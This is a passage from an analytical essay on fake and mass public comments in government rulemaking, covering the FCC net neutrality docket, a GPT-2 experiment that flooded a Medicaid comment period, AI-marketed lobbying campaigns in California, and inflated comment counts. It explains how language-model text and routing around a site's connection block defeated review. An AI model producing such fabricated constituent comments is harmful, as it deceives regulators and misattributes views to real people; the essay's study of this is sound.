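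This happened five years before ChatGPT. The most advanced writing tool anyone used was a table of synonyms, and over 16 million of the fake comments were made without one. An open filing system and a supply of stolen or invented names were enough. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would let the next one produce comments that seem genuine. Such comments could defeat Kao's method, which depends on many comments sharing the same structure. But the evidence that led to particular senders was an upload account, a stolen database and an email domain, which better prose would not have hidden.

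### What the FCC did with the comments

The FCC's commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, for repeal on 14 December 2017. In the final order, the FCC said it had focused on comments that addressed the legal and policy questions. It had not relied on comments "devoid of substance", or on identical or nearly identical messages that simply expressed support or opposition. It put the number of these messages in the "thousands", but there were millions. The FCC refused to delay the vote over fake names, because it had not relied on the comments submitted under them and because the Administrative Procedure Act did not require it to verify anyone's identity.

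Pai repeated the point the next month in letters to senators, which the FCC (2018) published. He wrote that the agency does not decide "merely by tallying the comments on either side" and that comments under false names had not affected its decision.

People who found their names in the docket got little help from the FCC. Sarah Reeves of Oregon found a comment filed under the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before its date. The FCC offered no way to remove it. In its standard reply to such complaints, the agency said that deleting comments could undermine its duty to respond to significant issues, and invited the person to file another comment disowning the first. The agency gave New York's investigators no substantive response during the first six months of their investigation.

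Two federal courts later ordered the FCC to release data about the comments. Civic Register's *FCC Ordered to Turn Over Data on Suspicious Net Neutrality Comments* (2018) describes the first ruling. In the second, reported by Common Dreams (2020), Judge Lorna Schofield rejected the agency's argument about commenters' privacy and wrote that the notice-and-comment process has failed if genuine comment is "drowned out by a fraudulent facsimile". Both cases concerned access to records, so neither gave the court grounds to undo the repeal.

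*Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) challenged the repeal itself. According to Justia's summary of the case, the appeals court declined to strike down the whole order. Cosgrove, who teaches internet regulation, explains that the judges upheld the central decision on how to classify broadband, sent three issues back to the FCC and struck down its attempt to override state laws.

### Whether the flood defeated review

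Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who voted against the repeal, described the public record as "littered with problems", as quoted in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*. Review was still possible, because grouping the copies removes most of the work. Reading all 22 million comments at one minute each would take about 235 people a year at 30 hours a week. The 800,000 comments that Kao could not group would take about nine people a year, a heavy but not unreasonable load for a federal agency. The third premise, that a reviewer must open every submission, therefore fails for most of this docket.

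The agency's defence is therefore plausible for the form comments. An official who discards 8 million copies of a sentence that contains no argument has lost nothing the law requires the agency to consider. The defence is weaker for the comments people wrote themselves. The FCC did not explain in its order how it identified the substantive ones. When Senate investigators asked how many hours it spent reviewing comments on its rules, it answered in March 2018 that it was still compiling the data. If staff went by outward signs such as length, much of the review of individual letters may have been nominal, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing the hours or the method.

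There is also no good evidence that the flood of comments changed the outcome. Pai had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived, and the vote followed party lines. Similarly, a conservative group claimed a "landslide" of comments against net neutrality in the 2014 docket, but the FCC, then under a Democratic majority, adopted the rules anyway.

The FCC did, however, use the total number of comments to justify one decision. The National Hispanic Media Coalition had asked the agency to add consumers' complaints about internet providers to the record and let the public comment on them. The FCC had released nearly 70,000 pages of complaints and related documents to the group. It refused the request, partly because the proceeding had already drawn "over 22 million comments" on consumers' views of the rules, including any harm they had suffered, and it thought the complaints very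 unlikely to reveal a problem that this record had missed. It had other reasons, including that most of the complaints were unverified. The total included the form comments, some of them fake, and two paragraphs later the FCC said it had not relied on the form comments.

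## Campaigns in which every message is worded differently

Kao could spot the synonym templates in the FCC's docket because the comments shared a structure. Two years later, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, used a federal website to file a thousand comments that shared no template. Harvard (2020) reported that Weiss had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, and realised how easily a program could flood a comment period.

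### The Idaho experiment

In October 2019 the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's request to make some recipients report that they were working. As Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, he took 18,896 comments about similar requests from 17 other states and replaced the names of their states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then used these comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year.

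The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, threw out about half as incoherent or irrelevant, and kept 1,001. A script on an old laptop then submitted these through the agency's web form at random intervals. After 897 comments the website stopped accepting connections from the laptop, so the script sent the other 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. In just over four days it filed 1,001 of the 1,810 comments on the request, or 55.3%. Weiss put the cost at under $100. Many of the comments made arguments that had already persuaded courts to block work requirements in other states, for example that sick people would lose their coverage. On the first business day after the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

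To test whether people could tell the bot's comments from others, Weiss recruited readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each reader first classified six easy examples as "bot" or "human", including three that Weiss chose because they were obviously nonsensical or off topic. Of 198 people, 108 got at least five right, and Weiss counted only their answers in the next round. Each of them then judged 20 comments drawn at random from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by other senders. Two people earned the bonus dollar offered for getting at least 20 of the 26 right. On average, the readers classified 49.63% correctly, about the same as random guessing.

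The people judging the comments tended to assume that a person had written them, rather than guessing at random. They labeled 67% of the human comments and 69% of the bot's comments as human, so the bot's text did not make them more suspicious.

The readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and were not specialists in Medicaid. Weiss had already removed the worst output, and he kept the comments to 100 words or fewer because the model was more likely to repeat itself or stop making sense in longer texts. Even so, one comment he filed mentions a daughter who was "laid off from her job one week after her termination". A patient official might have questioned that. The experiment is better evidence about quick reading, which is how an overloaded office reads, than about careful reading.

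Most of the work Weiss had to do is now unnecessary. GPT-2 could only imitate the kind of text it had seen, so he needed thousands of old comments on the same subject and a person to discard half the results. A current model follows instructions, so it can write a coherent letter of any length from the proposed rule and one line about the supposed sender, such as a retired plumber in Riverside who is worried about rewiring his house. The next line can describe a nurse in Anaheim with a different worry. This works on the first day of a comment period, before anyone else has written in, and very little of the output has to be discarded. Obtaining real people's names and getting messages past a website's defences have not become easier in the same way.

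### The emails about gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. Manufacturers would have had targets for selling zero-emission models, starting at 30% of sales in 2027 and rising to 90% in 2036. They would also have paid fees on gas models, which CalMatters (2025) put at $50 to $500 each. The rules would not have banned the sale of gas models or forced anyone to replace a working heater. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

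The district's board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 30,000 written comments on this one. More than 20,000 of them came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its client was Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm. The firm's clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign. At one minute per email, one person reading 30 hours a week would need about 11 weeks to read 20,000 emails.

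Both the volume and some of the contents made staff suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes an email that thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is less suspicious than it looks, because a platform that sends emails for its users may well send them all from its own account. It is harder to believe that someone who had followed the issue wrote the thank-you email, although real constituents make mistakes too.

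On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. Much of the later coverage treated three independent claims as one: that AI wrote the emails, that the people named had not agreed to them, and that the emails defeated the rules.

### What is known about the authorship, consent and effect of the emails

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. The Times investigation said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI tools on this campaign, but confirmed that it offers them to clients for personalising messages. He had earlier boasted about how varied the emails were in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, contrasting the "standardized form letters" of other platforms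 with his firm's "personalized 1-to-1 messages".

Personalising a letter doesn't require AI, because a synonym template or a web form with tick-boxes can do it. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that district staff examined the emails' language patterns and metadata but did not firmly conclude that AI had produced them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. CiviClick's advertising gives him some reason for doubt, but it shows only what the company could have done. Comparing all 20,000 texts, as Kao did for the FCC docket, might reveal a template, but it would not reliably show whether a language model or a careful copywriter had written them.

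There is direct evidence of a problem with consent, but not of its size. The district contacted a sample of the named senders, and five answered. Three said they knew nothing about the emails, and two confirmed theirs. Clevinger says the company approached more than half a million people from its database. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which is possible. There may also have been fewer senders than emails. Klink says in CiviClick's copy of the interview that the district amended the rules halfway through, so the campaign had to approach people a second time.

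Klink adds that the company guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds. Such a guarantee gives a contractor the same motive the lead generators had in 2017 to invent letters, but it isn't evidence that CiviClick invented any.

The claim that the emails decided the vote comes mainly from the people who sold and ran the campaign. In the sponsored article, Klink said that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said that "we won by one vote". The margin was actually two votes, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. Agency insiders, who had less to gain, told the Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Their view deserves some weight because they knew how unusual such a volume was, but the emails could have influenced the board without changing the result. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment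 on whether the campaign had swayed members.

The board was under a lot of other pressure. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to sue if it passed the rules. Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write, testify and pass resolutions, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Most board members are city or county politicians, and they split largely by region. All six members from Orange County and the Inland Empire voted no, while only one of the other six did.

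The members' own explanations are consistent with this. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) records what several of them said at the meeting. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, wanted to "let the market do what the market does". Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, objected to the cost for people on low incomes, and CalMatters reports that she also mentioned the federal warning. Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". His reason is the most likely of these to have been influenced by a large number of emails, though constituents could also have expressed their anger in other ways.

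Some of the board's directors later credited the rules' defeat to people who had spoken at the hearing. Their statement, Orange County's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, puts the number who "spoke out against" the rules at more than 250. That is roughly how many people took part on both sides combined, and Legal Planet describes a huge turnout of supporters. So at least some directors overestimated the opposition in the room, where they could see and hear it. The emails probably strengthened an opposition that had other sources, but the available evidence doesn't show that the rules would have passed without the emails.

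In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). ("Astroturf" is fake grassroots support.) None of the five offices had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote that month, and none appears to have announced one since. The board does not seem to have voted on the rules again. The older versions remain in effect, according to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*.

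### The Bay Area, North Carolina, Ohio and New Mexico

A similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer emails. In 2023 the Bay Area Air District adopted a rule that, from 2027, would stop property owners from replacing old water heaters with ordinary gas ones. In 2025 its board members received emails opposing the district's air quality rules, sent through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the utility and fossil fuel industries, obtained 85 of them through a public records request, according to the Sierra Club. The San Francisco Chronicle then contacted people named as senders and confirmed that at least ten had not agreed to the emails, including Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, who said his was forged.

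Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the campaign. The Chronicle's finding covers only ten or so of the 85 emails, but Green writes as though none of the 85 came from concerned residents. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, after the Chronicle had published its story, so the donation is weak evidence that Chevron paid for the emails. The council did not say what the money was for.

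On 4 November 2026 the Bay Area board kept the rule but delayed it until January 2028. The Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) lists new exemptions for low-income owners and for homes without enough space or electrical capacity. The board voted 16–1, and up to half of the owners who replace a heater may be able to avoid switching to an electric one, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026). The forged emails had been public knowledge for eight months, and the district gave the cost and difficulty of installation as its reasons for the changes. Board members could have read all 85 emails, so any harm came from giving them a false idea of who objected.

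In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce mass emails in support of a gas pipeline. Takemura cites 2025 reporting by E&E News that two county commissioners replied to emails that appeared to be from constituents, then learned that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. This is good evidence that some of the emails were falsely attributed, but it does not show how many were, or whether software wrote the text.

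The evidence from Ohio is weaker. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes officials "inundated with seemingly fake public feedback" against renewable energy. This description reports a suspicion and doesn't confirm who sent the comments or how they were written.

The closest official examination of such comments took place in New Mexico, where the state was considering an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. The office of the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* that about 60% were copies of one letter supporting the permit, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 more, mostly against the permit, came from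 only 17 addresses. Another 22 were submitted under the names of officials, local governments and organisations but all came from one computer, and several of the officials told Torrez that they had not written or authorised them.

Torrez wrote that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment. They do show that reviewers can tell little from the wording about whether comments came from real supporters, since a campaign that uses false names can send the same letter thousands of times and honest supporters can send thousands of different ones.

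### Assisted people and fabricated supporters

A comment is assisted if a real person knew which side it took on which proposal and chose to send it, however little of it she wrote. If nobody made that choice, or somebody else made it in her name, the supporter is fabricated. A woman who asks a chatbot to tidy up her objections may end up on the same docket, with the same letter, as a woman whose name a contractor copied from a database, but only the first woman chose to send it. A resident who dictates her objections in Spanish and has a model turn them into an English letter has plainly submitted an assisted comment, even though software wrote every word the agency reads.

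A real resident may also click "send" on a text she has not read. Supporters of the Bay Area rule offered something close to this. In its *Standard Sign On*, Bay Area Clean Air asks visitors to tell the air district not to back down, and promises to "deliver your name and message straight to the board". Someone who signs there knows the position and the recipient, so she is a genuine supporter, but she cannot vouch for sentences she has never seen. If the message includes an argument that electric heaters save money, the board can check it without her. If it also includes a claim that her son has asthma, and she has no son, that testimony is false even though her support is real. The sensible course is to treat her click like a signature on a petition, which shows only that she agrees.

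Weiss's experiment produced false testimony of this kind without any real person behind it. One comment, written as if by a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho, describes families who have no transport, computers or phones. The point about transport might be right, and an official could look into it, but readers would trust it because of the invented experience.

Consent can also be too general. Planning Magazine mentions an AI service in Britain that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review. The user is real, chose the service and may well oppose new housing anywhere. But by the fortieth project she probably doesn't know what the proposal is, so the planning office receives a specific objection that nobody holds. That comment is nearer to the fabricated end. So is a comment that an AI agent, told to look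 after its owner's interests, files without asking her. If the agent shows her the comment first and she approves it, the comment counts as assisted.

In New Mexico, residents told reporters that their names had appeared on comments in favour of the data centre after canvassers for the project had approached them. If a resident had only told a canvasser that she liked the idea, the comment would express her opinion but would still be falsely attributed, because she had not chosen to send it to a regulator. If she had signed something on the canvasser's tablet, whether the comment was falsely attributed would depend on what the canvasser had told her she was signing, which nobody could determine by analysing the text.

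A rule against AI-generated text would exclude some real commenters and miss some fraud. In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which would allow public agencies to ignore AI-generated feedback. As Planning Magazine describes it, the bill might let an agency disregard the woman who dictated in Spanish, but it would not cover a letter that a copywriter typed and sent under a stolen name. A better-targeted provision of the bill would clarify that "member of the public" does not include AI systems or autonomous agents. This would exclude the agent acting alone but not the woman who used a model to write.

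How much a comment's authorship matters depends on what the agency wants from the comment. An agency must answer a sound legal objection whoever or whatever wrote it, as the IRS's lawyers accept. Personal testimony is worthless if the person is invented, and a count of supporters is only as reliable as the names in it. Torrez therefore asked New Mexico's environment department to mark the suspect comments as unverified and to seek a ruling on whether they should count as evidence of "significant public interest" in the permit.

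## What the number of submissions can show

The dispute over Project Jupiter was partly about whether the comments showed "significant public interest", so the number of comments was part of the evidence. No such test applies when federal agencies write rules, but officials, reporters and campaigners still quote comment totals as a measure of what the public thinks.

### Whether numbers should count

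One view is that comments are information. An agency has to justify its rule with facts and law, and 10,000 people repeating a fact does not make it truer. The people who comment are also not a representative sample of the public. Many write because a group asked them to, so even if 90% of them agree, the public could be split in almost any way. Judge-Lord's *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* quotes a reply in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this position after several campaigns. The Bureau said that a rough count might give "insight as to public interest in a topic", but that the law required it to decide on the facts and the law in the record. Marcum and Paine also worry that a large total can hide the few comments that would help officials improve the rule.

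The opposing view is that many rules depend on values as well as facts. The National Park Service once proposed letting jet skis onto some of its waters, and thousands of people objected. Nina Mendelson, the legal scholar who counted the polar bear comments, complained that the agency "never engaged at all" with the many who wanted no jet skis there. Experts cannot calculate how much quiet a park should have. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that elections also give limited guidance on such questions, because candidates will not foresee some of them and relatively few regulatory issues come up in public debate. It adds that a letter with borrowed wording can still give the sender's reasons, and that companies pay professionals to draft their comments.

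Judge-Lord argues that a campaign may be one of the few signs of public opinion an official has, because pollsters rarely ask about a pending rule. Its size can also reflect how much an organisation will spend, how strongly its supporters feel and how likely the conflict is to spread. Officials sometimes treat totals as a sign of opinion. In 2015 Gina McCarthy, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a water pollution rule and that 87.1% were supportive. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns.

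This is a reasonable argument for letting officials consider the number of submissions, and it is stronger for elected bodies, whose members may vote as their constituents wish. But it depends on supporters having made some effort. If 40,000 people each write a letter, that shows they care about the issue. The same number of button clicks is weaker evidence, and 40,000 letters generated by a program show only that someone ran the program.

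### Whether campaigns change federal rules

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules that the Obama administration proposed in 2012 or later and finished before it left office. They compared these campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations, up to 20 per rule. They counted how often the EPA's written responses mentioned each campaign or comment. To work out how often the EPA had made the change the sender wanted, they also compared the draft and final rules on points such as how many businesses the rule covered, how strict its limits were and when it took effect.

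The EPA mentioned 81% of the campaigns at least once, about the same share as for the organisations' own comments (79%). However, it mentioned the average campaign three times and the average organisation's comment 14 times. The outcome matched the request on 26% of points for campaigns and 42% for organisations. The number of letters in a campaign had almost no correlation with either measure (0.01), although campaigns varied widely in size, with an average of 8,083 letters and a median of 285.

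The gap between 26% and 42% is hard to interpret because environmental groups and their allies ran most of the campaigns, while regulated businesses sent most of the other comments. When Balla and colleagues adjusted for sender type and comment length, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Judge-Lord's more basic objection is that the Sierra Club's form letters and its lawyers' technical comment belong to the same lobbying effort, so the agency may cite the lawyers more often even if the letters made it listen to them. Counting each organisation's letters as a separate campaign also treats allies with the same demands as independent cases. In Balla's data, 363 of the 1,049 campaigns concerned one climate rule, the Clean Power Plan. Allies who asked for the same change to that rule got the same result whether they sent 200 letters or 200,000, which would weaken any correlation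 between a campaign's size and its result.

Judge-Lord grouped organisations into coalitions that wanted the same outcome. The sample covered 31 rules with a mass campaign and 45 without, from 36 agencies. It contained 256 coalitions, counting each organisation that lobbied alone as a coalition. Research assistants compared the draft and final rules and scored each coalition from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it asked for).

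The clearest result was that coalitions supporting the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those opposing it. The estimated effect of campaigns varied with the statistical model, and in one model public-interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about a point lower than those that didn't. Letters probably don't make agencies do the opposite of what the writers ask. Judge-Lord suggests that a group's decision to campaign is related to its chances of success, and if groups campaign most when they expect to lose, campaigns will look harmful. Comparing the same organisation across different rules reduces this problem, and that comparison showed no benefit from campaigns either.

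Campaigns might work indirectly, by drawing in members of Congress who then press the agency. Legislators commented more on rules that attracted mass comments. Judge-Lord writes in the abstract that coalitions were more successful when they mobilised more legislators, but the regression estimate is a gain of 0.008 points per legislator, with a standard error of 0.023. The evidence that legislators' involvement made coalitions more successful is therefore very weak.

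Both studies could miss real influence. They include only proposals that became final rules, so they would leave out any campaign that persuaded an agency to abandon its proposal, as in a federal version of the Southern California vote. An agency may also write a milder draft because it expects a campaign, and the studies could fail to detect that. Balla and colleagues cite case studies in which campaigns seem to have influenced an agency, on organic food standards, the do-not-call registry and the FCC's 2014 plan for paid internet fast lanes. Researchers tend to choose such cases because they are striking, so these cases show that campaigns can work but not how often they do.

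What a comment contains seems to matter more than how many are submitted. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies were more likely to agree to clarify wording than to change policy.

The fourth premise of the argument about overload is that senders gain from sending more. If they do, the gain is probably not usually a different rule. Organisations may also run campaigns to attract members and donations, and a large enough number of submissions gets into the news.

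### The comment counter on Regulations.gov

In July 2026, a news report overstated the number of public comments on a proposed federal rule. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed changes to federal grants, including letting political appointees decide which research the government funds. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* reported just over 98,900 comments on 9 July. When the comment period closed four days later, the counter on Regulations.gov showed 496,769, according to McKenzie (2026). The next day, the Environmental Protection Network, which had filed comments on the proposal, treated the volume as a sign of public concern in a press release headed *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026). Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) still reported "almost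 half a million responses" on 20 July.

Part of the jump was presumably the usual rush before a deadline. Most of the rest probably came from the field on the comment form that asked how many people or entities an attached file represented. The same field had inflated the count for the IRS's digital asset rule.

*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* shows how easily a comment count can be inflated. On the morning of 16 July, a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness areas had 310 comments. Marcum and Haddad submitted one more, with an attachment that they said represented 999,999 entities. The next day the counter showed over a million.

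But their estimate of about 50,000 comments for the grant rule was much too low. OMB kept posting comments, and by October the docket held 164,654. That leaves about 332,000 of the reported comments unaccounted for, rather than 450,000. The press exaggerated the total roughly threefold but was right that the response was exceptional, since few dockets reach 100,000.

The field was meant to let an organisation deliver its members' letters in one file. In a reply to the July post, Judge-Lord reported checking every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed more than 99 comments. The only inflated claims came from senders who were not established organisations, since a group that lobbies an agency for years does not want to be caught lying to it. Judge-Lord would have kept bulk uploads but restricted them to organisations that could give, say, a tax number. Without bulk uploads, groups that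 want a high count will tell each supporter to file separately, and officials will have far more to sort.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question instead. Marcum and Haddad used archived copies of the site's code to date the removal to between 12:15 p.m. and 3:14 p.m. on 4 September. On 10 September the agency also reworded the label to explain that the count includes unpublished submissions.

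Nobody corrected the old totals. Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of these rules, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. The table shows some of the large gaps they found in that sample and elsewhere.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grant rule | 496,606 | 164,654 | Mostly inflated entries |
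| Bureau of Land Management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The July test |
| Safety directive for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated entry |
| Copyright Office rule on paying royalties | 91,510 | 0 | Probably an inflated entry |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | The EPA posts one example of each form letter |

Maintenance orders for a single aircraft model usually attract a handful of comments. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that total, but they could think of no other explanation. The EPA's gap has an innocent explanation, and it shows why switching to the posted figure doesn't solve the problem. The number posted can be far below the number of people who wrote in, and before September 2026 the number received could be far above it. Anyone who studies whether large campaigns succeed has to find out what each agency's totals include.

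### The sign-ins on Washington's "millionaires tax"

In the Washington State legislature, people can go online before a committee hearing and sign in as "pro" or "con" on a bill, and legislators see the totals. Unlike the letters in a comment docket, these sign-ins contain no text to read. In February 2026, people could sign in on SB 6346, a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Legislators had designated the bill an emergency measure, which ruled out a referendum, so signing in was one of the few ways for opponents to register their view.

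"Con" sign-ins reached record numbers, with over 60,000 for the Senate hearing on 6 February and over 100,000 for the House hearing on 24 February. Republicans cited the totals as proof that the public rejected the tax. KVI (2026), a talk-radio station, wrote of "over 160,000 people", which seems to be the sum of the two totals. If so, it double-counted anyone who signed in for both hearings.

The day before the House hearing, a group that supported the tax, Invest in Washington Now, alleged fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) gives the group's figures: at least 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing, more than 22,251 for the House hearing, and over 100 people falsely signed in as opponents by someone else. These people included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill, and Adam Glickman,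 a union official whose name was entered as "con" at 4:32 a.m., while he was asleep. The form asked for a name, address and contact details, but apparently nothing confirmed them. It did have a CAPTCHA, according to GeekWire, but a CAPTCHA is meant to block automated programs and doesn't stop a person from typing someone else's name.

Duplicates are weak evidence of fraud. Two people may be called James Kim, and some people submit a form twice because they are not sure it went through. Even if all 22,251 House duplicates were "con" entries, removing them would leave nearly 80,000. Impersonation is more serious because a stolen name usually appears only once, so a search for duplicates misses it. The legislature's first check was such a search. Committee chair April Berg told FOX 13 Seattle, in *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, that staff "did a quick control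 f" after nearly 200 people had complained.

The known victims also, oddly, include a bill's own sponsor, who was signed in as an opponent. A false entry like that adds only one to the count and is very likely to be noticed, so whoever made it may have wanted to mock supporters or discredit the count more than to raise it.

### Testing the ten-to-one margin

A blog post, *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), argued that supporters of the tax had looked for fraud only on the other side. Its author downloaded all 123,289 sign-ins on the evening of 23 February and ran the same tests on both sides.

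The simplest test was to compare sign-ins by time of day. Opponents' sign-ins dropped overnight, as one would expect of people who live in Washington. But on 20 February, 934 supporters signed in between 1 and 6 a.m., at a fairly steady rate of nearly 190 an hour.

The author then checked whether those 934 names also appeared during the day. Only 127 (13.6%) did, compared with about 86% in 10,000 simulations that drew 934 names at random from the full list of supporters. This comparison is a poor one because most people on the list had signed in during the day, so names drawn from it will mostly be daytime names. A real supporter who signs in once, at 2 a.m., will not show up in the daytime records unless someone else has the same name. Opponents failed the test too, on all five nights, with overlaps of 21–25% where the simulations predicted 90–94%. Since both sides fail the test every time,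 it probably can't distinguish real people who sign in at night from fake ones.

The third test looked for repeated names. If *n* people sign in and their names come from a pool of *N* equally common ones, the expected number of repeats is

n − N(1 − e^(−n/N)).

The author overestimated how many names would repeat among the 934 overnight supporters. The author expected about 60 repeats, found none, and concluded that someone had probably prepared a list with no name on it twice. But 60 repeats would require a pool of only about 7,000 names, and supporters had already used 9,919 different ones. The author estimated the pool as u²/(2s − u), where *u* is the number of different daytime names and *s* is the number of daytime sign-ins. Since *s* is never smaller than *u*, this estimate can never be larger than *u*, however many names the pool contains.

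The relevant pool is everyone who might have signed in, not just those who already had. In a state of about eight million people, a pool of 200,000 to 300,000 names is quite plausible. The author acknowledges that the result would not hold for a pool that large, but finds that size implausible because it is 20 to 30 times the number of supporters who took part. With 300,000 names, the formula gives about 1.5 repeats, and roughly one honest batch in four would have none. The timing is then the only real oddity. It deserves an explanation, but the public records contain no internet addresses that might provide one.

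The post's main claim is that opponents still far outnumbered supporters after accounting for fraud. After removing names that appeared only overnight, the author counts 90,408 "legitimate" opponents and 9,112 supporters, a ratio of about ten to one. "Legitimate" here means only that a name appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., and the post says that the records do not verify identity. A stolen name entered at two in the afternoon would count as legitimate, and Hunt counts as a legitimate opponent if either of her two false entries was submitted during the day. The author removed about 3% of the opponents' names and 8% of the supporters', too few to change the ratio much.

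The blog's author compares the method to a risk-limiting audit, in which election officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result to confirm who won. But other officials have already checked who was entitled to vote before such an audit, while the author did not check any sign-ins against anything outside the file.

Still, if all 9,112 supporters were real, over 81,000 of the opponents' names, or nine in ten, would have to be false for the two sides to be equal. Nobody has produced evidence of fraud near that scale. More opponents than supporters almost certainly signed in, but the ratio is uncertain. If a third of the opponents' names were false, it would be between six and seven to one.

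Even an accurate count would mostly have measured how well each side had organised. Washington Senate Republicans say in *NEWSFLASH*, their summary of the session, that they "led a grassroots call to action" to get people to sign in, and they call the tax the most unpopular bill in state history. The sign-ins show only that it drew the most recorded opposition. About 100,000 people is a little over 1% of the state's population, and the rest did not give a view.

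The House passed an amended version of the bill on 9 March (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report ESSB 6346*, 2026), and the legislature gave final approval before the session ended. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, Berg said an initial check had found "potentially tens of thousands" of fraudulent or duplicate entries, but she did not give separate figures for the two. She said the House's Chief Clerk was investigating and the attorney general's office knew of the problem. That office told reporters it does not generally confirm or deny investigations. Neither the clerk nor the attorney general appears to have published findings.

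## Grouping duplicate submissions

De-duplication software groups identical or nearly identical submissions, and a person reads one from each group. This tests the third premise of the overload argument, that a reviewer must open a submission to learn what it is worth. In *Legal Considerations in e-Rulemaking* (2011), ACUS advises that US agencies must consider every comment, but that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require a person to read each of many identical or nearly identical ones.

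The amount of reading that grouping saves depends on which letters the software treats as the same. Two letters can match character for character, share most of their words, or make the same argument in different words, and each kind of match needs a different method to detect it.

### Identical text

The simplest method is hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and two different texts almost never do. The software first puts each comment in lower case and strips out punctuation and extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't change the code. It then computes a code for each comment and groups the comments whose codes match. This is fast even for millions of comments, because the software never has to compare one comment with another. Kao used it for the first pass over the FCC docket.

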